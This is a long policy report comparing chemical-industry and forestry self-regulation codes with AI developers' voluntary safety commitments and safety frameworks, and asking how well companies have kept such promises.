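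Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used another instrumental variable to remove the effect of selection. The law required companies to control a group of hazardous air pollutants. If these made up a large share of a company's emissions, it had to cut them whether or not it joined Responsible Care, so keeping the code's promise to reduce pollution cost it little extra. The necessary equipment burns or absorbs gases before they leave the plant and is unlikely to prevent explosions or falls.

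"Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents" estimated that Responsible Care cut accidents at member plants from 4.31 to 1.32 a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. The result is statistically weak, as it is significant only at the 10% level. It also implies that without the code, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents per plant as nonmembers. The paper's estimates are also inconsistent with each other. For accidents involving dangerous chemical processes or breaches of rules related to the code, it put the yearly rate without the code at 6.70 per 100 plants. These accidents are a subset of all accidents, so their rate can't be higher than the 4.31 estimated for all accidents.

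Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried matching, which pairs each member plant with nonmember plants that were about equally likely to belong, based on their size, industry and other recorded characteristics. By this method, the code prevented 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, equal to roughly 30% of the members' actual accident rate. Matching can't account for unrecorded differences, such as how seriously managers already took safety. Still, the smaller figure seems safer to rely on. At $26 million of property damage per accident, that reduction would save members about $180 million a year.

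### Why safety might improve when pollution does not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the difference comes from how much the company gained by keeping each promise. An accident can bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Managers can often prevent one by paying attention, and workers want to avoid getting hurt anyway. But many toxic emissions were legal and cost the company nothing, while cutting them could mean buying new equipment or redesigning production.

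Share prices support part of this explanation. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied 92 chemical accidents and found that the responsible company lost an average of about 1% of its market value within five days. If a worker died, it lost a further 2.6%. Owners clearly pay at least part of the cost of an accident.

But nonmembers also pay for their accidents, so cost alone can't explain why members would become safer than nonmembers. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that the code drew executives' attention to hazards that were already bad for business, because it required plants to audit their own safety and the chief executive to sign the annual report. On this view, the code worked as a reminder, which can help only if the company has its own reasons to act on it.

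If the cost of accidents were the main reason, the code should have worked best against fatal accidents, which cost companies the most. But the estimated reduction in fatal accidents was smaller in percentage terms and could easily have been due to chance. The data included only about a hundred fatal accidents, though, which is too few to settle the question.

The benefit also seems not to have lasted. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the code helped only at first, or that the rest of the industry caught up. The early estimate may also have been wrong.

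Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly, for instance by checking whether the code did more for companies that faced larger lawsuits. It remains plausible, partly because it fits the theory of self-enforcing agreements, in which companies keep a promise without the threat of punishment because doing so is already in their interest.

### What independent audits changed

King and Lenox argued that a code like this might need "informed outsiders" who could check on members and penalize them. The association tried peer review in 1996, but it was voluntary, and the reviewers didn't measure emissions or look for breaches of the law. In 2002 the association approved mandatory certification by independent auditors, which took effect in 2005. Every member had to pass its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

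The change let researchers test whether third-party monitoring could make a weak code effective. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared how emissions changed after 2005 at members' plants and at plants outside the code, and found no detectable effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no detectable effect.

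These results don't prove that the audits were useless. Serious accidents are rare (150 at 1,460 plants over sixteen years in Li and colleagues' earlier draft), so even a fairly large improvement might have been hard to detect. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's 2013 draft of the emissions paper also contains hints that members' emissions began to fall relative to others' in 2009 and 2010. This may be because audits take several years to change a factory, but a recession was also disrupting production at the time.

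The most likely reason for the disappointing result is that certification didn't require emissions to be below any particular level. Vidovic and colleagues explain that a certificate showed that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. A company could pass the audit by setting itself easy goals and documenting them carefully.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Responsible Care modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard that also certifies management systems. Vidovic and colleagues describe the two most systematic studies of that standard, and both found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. One difference is that companies chose to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas the chemical association imposed its certificate on every member. Plants that volunteer for an audit may already be planning to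 improve, and it can be hard, even in a careful study, to separate the effect of those plans from the effect of the audit.

The auditors may also have had little to add to what the law required. In 1988, laws and regulations covered 13% of the activities that Responsible Care required, and by 2002 they covered 75%. By then, nonmembers had to do most of the same things, and inspectors could fine them if they didn't. As for accidents, Li and colleagues think that plants may already have been following the safety rules because it was in their interest.

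An auditor's report matters only if someone acts on it. Barnett and King mention reports that the association eventually disciplined some lax members, but the threat of expulsion had been empty for more than a decade. In the nuclear industry, whose code King and Lenox offer as a contrast, a government regulator could step in when a plant ignored its peers.

The audits continue. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports nearly 1,200 audited plants and a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. The 2024 edition had shown a 2% rise since 2017, alongside a 14% increase in the number of plants reporting. Neither edition compares members with nonmembers, so the figures can't show what the code achieved.

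### What the industry got out of it

Barnett and King used stock prices to explain why companies would keep Responsible Care going even if it did little for the environment. They followed 735 companies with chemical operations from 1980 to 2000 and measured how each one's share price moved after an accident at another company. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme.

Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. This loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, then became negligible once the code was in place.

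Barnett and King found that the time since Bhopal didn't explain the change, which suggests that investors weren't simply forgetting the disaster. The damage to the rest of the industry also fell mainly for accidents at member companies. Before the code, these had done more damage than accidents at other companies, but afterwards they no longer did. Other changes around 1990 may have contributed, such as the government's new emissions reports, which also gave investors more information about individual companies.

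Members of Responsible Care were no better protected than nonmembers when another company had an accident. A company could therefore free ride by staying outside the code and still benefiting from the industry's improved reputation. The code survived anyway, and Barnett and King admit that they don't fully know why.

Barnett and King suspect that the code worked through communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears. People who already understand a plant's risks learn less about the rest of the industry from an accident there. But Barnett and King didn't measure how much members communicated, so this part of their account is conjecture.

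The tours may have shown people accurately that the plants were safer than they had feared, but they may also have reassured people more than the facts justified. In the Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King calls the programme a financial success but worries that such codes win "undue credence" from regulators and the public. If a company shares in the better reputation regardless of its own emissions, it has little reason to spend money on reducing them.

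This also shows that making conduct visible is not enough to make a promise self-enforcing. Anyone could look up a member's emissions in the government's register, so other members could detect high emissions quickly. But the code set no emissions limit for plants, so high emissions weren't a breach that other members could punish.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers' promises most resemble Responsible Care in letting each company decide what counts as success. At the Seoul summit, developers agreed to set their own risk thresholds, much as chemical companies set their own targets for waste. The White House Accord's four layers of control, including the outside auditor, are all process standards, so a company could have all four without making its models any safer. The chemical industry's experience suggests that auditors will achieve little if they check only that the right procedures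 exist.

The contrast between accidents and pollution, if it is real, suggests that AI codes will work best against harms that also hurt the developer. A company whose AI agent deletes a customer's files may lose the customer, so a code could well help by keeping its executives alert to this risk. But if the company's model helps a stranger make a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who have no dealings with the company. Promises to prevent that kind of harm are more like the promise to cut pollution, and developers will probably need a stronger reason to keep them.

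AI developers also share a reputation, so they may find a code worth having even if it doesn't change what they do. After a serious accident, a joint promise could calm investors and legislators before anyone knew whether the signatories were behaving differently. Legislators who had been about to act might then wait.

The comparison is poor in other ways. Responsible Care had well over a hundred members, while the Accord has six. Six companies can watch one another more closely, and each has more to lose if the code fails. But six are too few for the statistical methods researchers used to study the chemical industry, so judging the effect of an AI code will depend on detailed evidence about particular decisions.

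Competition is probably harsher in AI too. A chemical company that cut its emissions had to spend money, but it seldom risked losing its market to a rival within weeks, as an AI developer that delays a model may. Chemical companies often failed to go beyond their own interests even under this milder pressure, so the comparison gives little reason for optimism that AI developers would keep promises to delay models.

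The chemical studies also provide almost no evidence about the worst disasters. They measure emissions, injuries and deaths in ordinary years, and no one can tell from them whether Responsible Care made another Bhopal less likely. The rarest and largest accidents are a central worry for AI, and a developer with a good record on small incidents might not be prepared for a large one.

Researchers could discover the weaknesses of Responsible Care only because the government had begun collecting emissions reports in 1987, two years before members ratified the code. King and Lenox think a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable public register. Developers who want to show that a new code has changed their conduct would have to start publishing the same safety measurements, in the same form, before the code takes effect, because they could not collect the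 earlier data afterwards.

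## Learning from forestry certification

Chemical companies wrote Responsible Care themselves, and the public had little way of telling which of them kept to it. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) tried to avoid both problems. Environmental groups, timber companies and community organizations founded it in 1993, a year after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a treaty to protect forests. They wrote the rules together and created a label for wood and paper from forests managed by those rules, so that a company that pays for better forestry might earn the money back.

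### How the Forest Stewardship Council works

The FSC's members decide what counts as good forestry. Each member joins an environmental, social or economic chamber. FSC's *Governance* explains that each chamber has a third of the vote, split equally between members from the Global North and the Global South. Within each half, organizations hold 90% of the vote and individuals hold the rest. Timber companies and other business organizations from the North therefore together hold 15% of the total vote, however many join.

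A change to the rules needs the support of all three chambers, so any one of them can block it. At the October 2025 assembly, members voted on 36 motions and passed 16, according to FSC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The Forest Stewardship Council's principles are broad. One, for example, requires forest managers to conserve biological diversity, and national or regional standards define what that means in practice. A forest owner who wants the label hires a certifier, usually a private company, to inspect the forest against the local standard. The certifier can grant a certificate and later suspend or withdraw it. Another organization, Assurance Services International, checks the certifiers.

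A sawmill could mix logs from a certified forest with others and label everything, so companies that process or trade the wood also need a chain-of-custody certificate, which covers how they track it. The FSC system had about 68,000 of these in 2025, roughly 40 for every forest certificate. Fraud by any of these companies can put the label on wood from a forest that no one has inspected.

Much of the early demand for the label came from large retailers, which campaigners could embarrass more easily than they could a remote logging company. After protests at its stores, the American chain Home Depot promised in 1999 to favour certified wood. For a sawmill, losing Home Depot's business matters far more than losing a few principled shoppers. Some big buyers also help to write the rules as members of the FSC. Eco-Business' *Debate over forest certification speaks of change, challenges* notes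 that IKEA and Kimberly-Clark are members.

### The industry's own codes

American forest companies had a bad reputation by the early 1990s. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that about 55% of respondents to the industry's own polls thought it did not practise sustainable forestry. In 1990 the US government listed the northern spotted owl as threatened, which ended logging on about 9 million acres of the Pacific Northwest.

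The American Forest & Paper Association (AF&PA), the companies' trade association, launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994 and required its members to adopt it. The code quickly covered a great deal of land because members owned about 90% of the industrial timberland in the United States, by the count in AF&PA's *Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) Program* (1999). But at first it did not include independent certification. Critics attacked it for this, and the association also lost members over the code, according to BuildingGreen's *AF&PA Loses Members Over Sustainable Forestry* (1996). A separate non-profit organization now runs the SFI.

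Forest owners in Europe set up a third scheme in 1999, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). It endorses national schemes, including the SFI, rather than writing one standard for every country. Wood Central's *More Than 7 Per Cent of the World’s Forests Are Now PEFC-Certified* reports that the PEFC endorsed the systems of Türkiye and Lithuania in 2025.

The industry-founded schemes now cover more land than the FSC. Regional figures from PEFC (2026) imply a total of about 300 million hectares, compared with 171 million for the FSC. More than half of the 300 million is in North America. Some forests hold both certificates and count towards both totals.

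### How producers choose between codes

Suppose a forest owner can follow a strict code, which adds $5 to the cost of each cubic metre of wood, or an easy code, which adds $2. The owner's best choice depends on what buyers accept. The invented figures below show the owner's gain or loss per cubic metre, compared with selling uncertified wood to buyers who don't care about labels.

| What buyers do | Strict code | Easy code | No code | Owner chooses |
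|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $4 extra for either label | −$1 | +$2 | $0 | Easy code |
| Pay $4 extra for the strict label only | −$1 | −$2 | $0 | No code |
| Pay $6 extra for the strict label only | +$1 | −$2 | $0 | Strict code |
| Refuse unlabelled wood, costing the owner $10 | −$5 | −$2 | −$10 | Easy code |
| Refuse wood without the strict label, costing the owner $10 | −$5 | −$12 | −$10 | Strict code |

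If buyers treat the two labels as equal, a forest owner chooses the cheaper one, even when buyers refuse all unlabelled wood. The strict code then loses members and comes under pressure to relax its rules. But if buyers prefer the strict label and don't pay enough for it, the owner may join neither code, which could be worse for the forest than joining the easier one.

Rival codes compete for recognition by buyers as well as for members. For years, the US Green Building Council's rating system for environmentally friendly buildings gave credit only for FSC wood. SFI (2009) called on the council to recognize the SFI and other rival labels as well. If the council agreed, forest owners could sell builders wood that earned the credit without meeting the FSC's rules.

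This competition seems to have raised the industry's standards. The SFI began without independent certification and later added it as an option. Its environmental rules also came to resemble the FSC's in some respects, though they remained less strict about industrial forestry. Buyers won't accept an industry code as an alternative unless it looks reasonably similar to the strict one.

The effect on the FSC is harder to judge, because nobody knows how strict it would have become without competitors. It had refused to certify most plantations created by clearing natural forest after 1994. In 2022 its members agreed to move that date to the end of 2020 for companies that repair the harm they have done. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* treats this as a cynical surrender to the wood industry, which it accuses of vetoing the most important reforms.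 The FSC could reply that a company with no chance of a certificate has little reason to restore anything. Both views may be partly right.

British forest owners gain little by shopping around for a certification scheme, because both schemes audit against the same national standard. *Area of forestry land under certified sustainable management schemes*, a British government publication, notes that many woodlands hold both certificates. The schemes can compete on price and service, but not by offering easier rules.

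### The threat of expulsion

A code also needs a way to keep out companies that want only its reputation. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, used data on more than 4,000 firms to compare four American trade association codes: the SFI, Responsible Care, a code for chemical distributors and one for textile makers.

According to Lenox, more polluting firms tended to join at least one code, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The codes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that did not comply, and the less successful codes did not. According to Nash, the forestry and chemical distributors' codes were among those that used expulsion. Responsible Care, which dirtier firms tended to join, relied on telling other members which firms were lagging, and the textile code relied on peer pressure.

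This pattern fits the theory that a credible threat of expulsion discourages poor performers from applying. But four codes are a very small sample, and Lenox calls the explanation speculation. The codes also differed in other ways. For instance, the textile association didn't require members to adopt its code, and only about a third did.

The chemical distributors' history suggests why some associations are willing to expel members. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check the companies that distributed their products, so a distributor might face a different audit from each manufacturer. The distributors asked for a single independent audit instead, and their association made it compulsory in 1998. The association expelled nine companies for refusing it. It could bear to lose them because the remaining members needed the audit to satisfy their suppliers.

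Nash concludes that codes may work best when large, well-known businesses impose them on their trading partners. Such a business can punish a breach by buying or selling elsewhere, and unlike a trade association, it doesn't depend on the offender's membership fees.

Expulsion from a voluntary code is a weaker penalty when the expelled member can join another one. In 2013 the FSC cut its ties with APRIL, an Indonesian pulp and paper group that environmental groups accused of large-scale deforestation. PEFC, another certification scheme, now lists APRIL among its international stakeholder members. This membership doesn't prove that APRIL's forests are badly managed today, and the company has since sought to return to the FSC.

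### What certification did for forests

Forests are easier to study than many industries because satellites can record when trees disappear. As in the chemical studies, researchers can compare changes in forest loss between certified areas and similar uncertified ones. This comparison can't rule out that an owner changed practices for some other reason at the time of certification.

Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), in *Does Eco-Certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, made this comparison in Mexico and found no detectable effect of FSC certification on deforestation. This may be because people who live by selling timber already have a reason not to clear their forests. The result also doesn't show whether certification helped wildlife or improved working conditions, which it could do without changing the amount of forest.

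*Impacts of Nonstate, Market-Driven Governance on Chilean Forests* (Heilmayr and Lambin, 2016) examines three private attempts to stop companies in Chile from replacing natural forest with plantations: an agreement between timber companies and environmental campaigners, a certificate founded by the industry, and Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certification. They reduced deforestation on participating properties by 2% to 23%, and arrangements in which the industry and environmentalists collaborated did better than more confrontational ones. These companies were clearing natural forest, so a promise to stop could change what they did.

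The FSC promises more than preventing deforestation. *Continuities of Inequality through Market-Based Regulation of Extractivist Commodity Chains*, an article about the Chilean forest industry, argues that private schemes such as the FSC perpetuate ecological problems and social inequality. Certification could reduce the clearing of natural forest while leaving neighbouring communities in conflict with a plantation company.

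Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) reported more mixed effects in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*. They compared villages in certified logging areas of Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, with villages in uncertified ones between 2000 and 2008. Certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points and the incidence of air pollution by 31%. It had no significant effect on fires, and the area of small gaps inside the forest grew by 4 square kilometres on average.

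*FSC-Certified Forest Management Benefits Large Mammals Compared to Non-FSC* (Zwerts et al., 2024) analysed 1.3 million camera-trap photographs from 14 logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. The cameras recorded mammals more often in certified areas, and the difference was greatest for large species and those of high conservation concern, such as forest elephants and gorillas. Mammals over 100 kilograms appeared about 2.7 times as often.

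Logging roads let hunters into the forest, and the FSC's rules require companies to control hunting, for example by closing old roads. That makes the result plausible, but Zwerts and colleagues compared the areas only after certification, so some of the certified areas may have had more elephants to begin with.

In a recent study highlighted in the FSC's annual report, Inoussa Boubacar and Yaya Sissoko examined data from 70 countries between 2000 and 2021. They found that certification helped to maintain or increase forest cover, most strongly in lower-middle-income countries. National totals are weaker evidence than comparisons of individual forests, because a country that gets better at protecting its forests may also have more of them certified.

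In these studies, forestry certification worked better than Responsible Care did on pollution, though not in every case. It seems to have helped most where companies had harmful practices that an inspector could see on site, such as replacing natural forest or leaving roads open to hunters.

### When the forest owner pays the certifier

Companies choose and pay the FSC certifiers that inspect them. A certifier that refuses too many certificates may lose customers to a more lenient one. This pressure can matter even without bribery, because an inspector can treat a doubtful case as either a minor fault or a serious one.

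The FSC also has a financial interest in certifying many companies, because certificate holders pay it an annual fee, which certifiers collect under the policy in FSC's *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)*. Certifiers can vote on the FSC's rules. A membership list from FSC US (2023) includes the certifier SCS Global Services in the economic chamber, alongside timber and paper companies.

In Ukraine, Earthsight, a British group that investigates environmental crime, documented illegal logging in state forests that had FSC certificates. The FSC acknowledged corruption and weak law enforcement in the country. It said it investigates reported offences, suspends or ends certificates when it confirms an offence, and expels the holder in extreme cases. Earthsight objected that the FSC was failing to act against the certifiers that had approved the companies. If the FSC punishes only the forest manager,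 the certifier has little reason to be stricter next time.

Other environmental groups complain that the system lets deforesters sell products under the label, according to Eco-Business' *Pressure on FSC to address transparency and conflict of interest concerns*. The FSC has promised changes and has recently put much of its effort into catching false claims along the supply chain. If a trader buys 100 cubic metres of certified wood and sells 150 as certified, each customer's paperwork may look correct. The fraud becomes obvious only when someone compares the trader's purchases with its sales.

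The FSC now makes such comparisons in supply chains it considers risky. Lesprom's *FSC defends integrity amid criticism, cites blockchain tracing and 2024 Eurasia probe* reports that an investigation of birch plywood led the FSC to block four certificate holders. In 2025 the FSC also launched FSC Trace, a system for recording transactions. Its members asked it only to evaluate whether all certificate holders should be required to have their volumes tracked. Soil Association's *FSC General Assembly 2025* explains that this work will begin by assessing costs and effects on participants.

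Better records should make it harder to pass off uncertified wood as certified, but they don't help if the certifier assessed the forest too leniently. Fixing lenient assessments probably means changing who chooses and pays the certifier, a reform that has made auditors in other industries report more honestly.

### Would buyers insist on safer AI?

Buyers can't easily tell how safe an AI model is, just as they can't easily tell where a plank of wood came from. *AI Certification* (2021) presents certification as a way to reduce the gap between what sellers and buyers know. But certification will change what developers do only if buyers care about what the certificate covers.

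Companies that buy AI models have good reasons to pay for safety that protects their own data and code, but they gain almost nothing if a model refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. Buying from a developer that takes this second risk seriously is like buying certified wood, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

Timber buyers cared about certification partly because campaigners pressed them to, and the same might work for AI. When awarding contracts, governments could also favour developers that keep a code, a reward Lenox suggests for self-regulation in general. Cloud companies that sell other developers' models could refuse to offer uncertified models, much as chemical manufacturers refused to use careless distributors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that governments require developers to buy insurance, which would let the insurer set safety standards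 for the whole industry.

An AI buyer would find it harder to walk away from a supplier than Home Depot did, because Home Depot could get similar planks from many others. Only a few companies make the most capable models. If one model is clearly better at writing software, a customer that rejects it on principle may fall behind its competitors. Buyers would have the most influence when several developers offer models of about the same quality.

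Buyers also can't address some dangers. A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before selling it, and during that time customers can't refuse to buy it. A developer that lets anyone download a model for free doesn't depend on sales of that model either. Buyer pressure is therefore better suited to promises about products than to promises about research or internal use.

AI developers can already choose between codes, as Meta did when it signed the White House Accord but not the European code. Meta may have wanted the easiest rules, or it may have had political or legal reasons. A company that refuses to sign the European code is still subject to the EU's AI Act.

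Shopping around for lenient rules or auditors is a greater danger where no law backs the codes. Each developer writes its own safety framework, so it can give itself easier rules without switching codes. Under the Accord it also hires its own auditor, and it can look for a lenient one unless someone sets minimum standards for auditors. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that voluntary governance sets a minimum standard that binds only those who sign, and that a certificate means little without a trusted outside verifier. It acknowledges that an industry group with accredited laboratories and independent auditors could do better.

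Anyone setting up such a group should try to win over the largest buyers early. If a few governments and cloud companies agree on what a certificate must cover before rival labels appear, developers will have less to gain from starting a weaker label. The agreed requirements could also serve as a common minimum for several codes, as the national forestry standard does in Britain.

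## Checking how AI developers have kept earlier promises

Outsiders can check less about AI developers than about certified forests or American chemical plants. Inspectors can visit the forests, and anyone can look up the plants' toxic emissions. The evidence on whether AI developers have kept their promises comes mainly from documents they chose to publish, along with some leaks and a few publicly visible decisions, such as the release of a model.

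### The White House commitments

The 2023 White House commitments include no test for whether a company has kept them. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company stores the weights securely, limits access to staff who need it, and has a programme to detect insider threats.

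A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

Scores varied widely around the average of 52%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

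| Commitment | Average score | A detail behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies make neither, and most of those passed automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | Every company described what its model can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with the government |
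| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helps citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The lowest average score, for protecting weights, should be read with caution. The paper's detailed score sheet gives Palantir full marks, but its text gives the company zero. Counting those marks would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero. Some of the sixteen companies also develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect.

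The study measures what companies disclosed rather than what they did. A company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

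A high score can mislead too. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, yet a whistleblower quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* said it rushed internal testing of GPT-4o through in one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse.

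Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, told Transformer that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the commitments specifically mention. Meta replied that it tests whether models can hack autonomously, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Google, Microsoft and Meta also paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought even this arguably complied, because the promise was so vague.

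The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. This is a selection effect, as in Responsible Care, though here the better performers joined first. The study has no scores from before July 2023 or from companies that never signed, so it can't show what signing changed.

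### Who published a safety framework

The companies' Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, which fell due in February 2025, is easier to check. By December 2025, four companies had joined the original sixteen, and twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

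Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies when they signed. By March 2025, about a month after the deadline, METR (2025) had nine more to analyse, from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. No other signatory published one during the rest of the year.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Three of these eight signatories are Chinese. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that no Chinese signatory had kept the promise. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

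The nine new policies are probably the best evidence that a joint code changed what AI developers did. The companies had no such policies before, they promised to write them by a certain date, and most did. Some might have written one without the code, because legislators were already considering similar requirements.

A company can publish a document that leaves out some of what it promised. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had missed at least one part of the commitment (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). xAI had only a draft policy then and finished it in August.

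In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found many promises too vague to tell whether the company had kept them. They gave low scores, which they think may be natural in a field much younger than those industries.

### Models released without a safety report

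In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, a developer's summary of a model's abilities and safety tests. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, and it published a card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 didn't need one because it was not a frontier model.

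OpenAI's reply has some merit. The first White House text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best, and the September 2023 version covered models more powerful than the company's own best, but GPT-4.1 met neither condition. Google's reply is weaker, because anyone could use the model during those weeks, whatever Google called the release. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that companies at Seoul also agreed to be open about how they carry out their commitments. That promise sets no deadline for reporting on each model, so critics could more easily show that Google was late than that it had broken a commitment.

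In the week it released GPT-4.1, OpenAI promised to publish reports on capabilities and safeguards with each new model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. This promise was part of a revised policy that loosened another promise.

### How promises changed under competition

A company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under conditions OpenAI set for itself, it would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep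 its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Outsiders should at least find out if OpenAI uses this escape clause, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the other three conditions. The revision also drew criticism because, according to Fortune (2025), it no longer required OpenAI to test whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had promised in its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

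Some of Anthropic's promises remain unconditional. For instance, it still promises to maintain at least its existing protections against people with basic scientific training using its models to make biological weapons. But its promise to delay the most capable future models, those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, now depends on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
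|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, unless it loses its lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
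| A close competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row is the case in which a promise would be hardest to keep. Anthropic added in April that it might also pause in circumstances outside the first three rows. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so, which is not a promise.

Anthropic argues that it changed the promise because of a collective action problem. If one careful company paused development while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

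The argument is stronger than the usual complaint that restraint is expensive, because Anthropic claims that stopping alone could make the world less safe. But in Gan's model of three competing companies, one company's slowdown somewhat reduced the chance of catastrophe, partly because its rivals slowed down too. Anthropic's claim therefore depends on how much safety would suffer if it fell behind, which nobody has measured. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would become too hard.

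Anthropic did not breach the policy by changing it, because it followed its own amendment procedure. An employee who defended the revision in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will instead rely on arguments that it itself finds reasonable.

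The Seoul commitments are harder to reconcile with the new policy. Anthropic promised at Seoul to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, and it made no exception for cases where competitors were careless. But each signatory sets its own thresholds, so Anthropic could probably argue that it still complies.

Companies also change their policies for reasons other than competition. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy in less than three years. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for its next safety level before building models that needed the current one, because it found the requirement needlessly complex. Two months later it decided that one of its security standards need not protect against rogue employees with sophisticated skills, explaining that few employees could steal a model and that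 the change would hardly affect the risk. These may be sensible corrections, but they also show how easily a company can relax a policy that it alone controls.

When Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, it offered more information in return. It now promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, have outsiders review reports on its most capable models, and commission a yearly check on whether it followed its own procedures. Outsiders may therefore learn more about Anthropic's models than before but have less to hold the company to.

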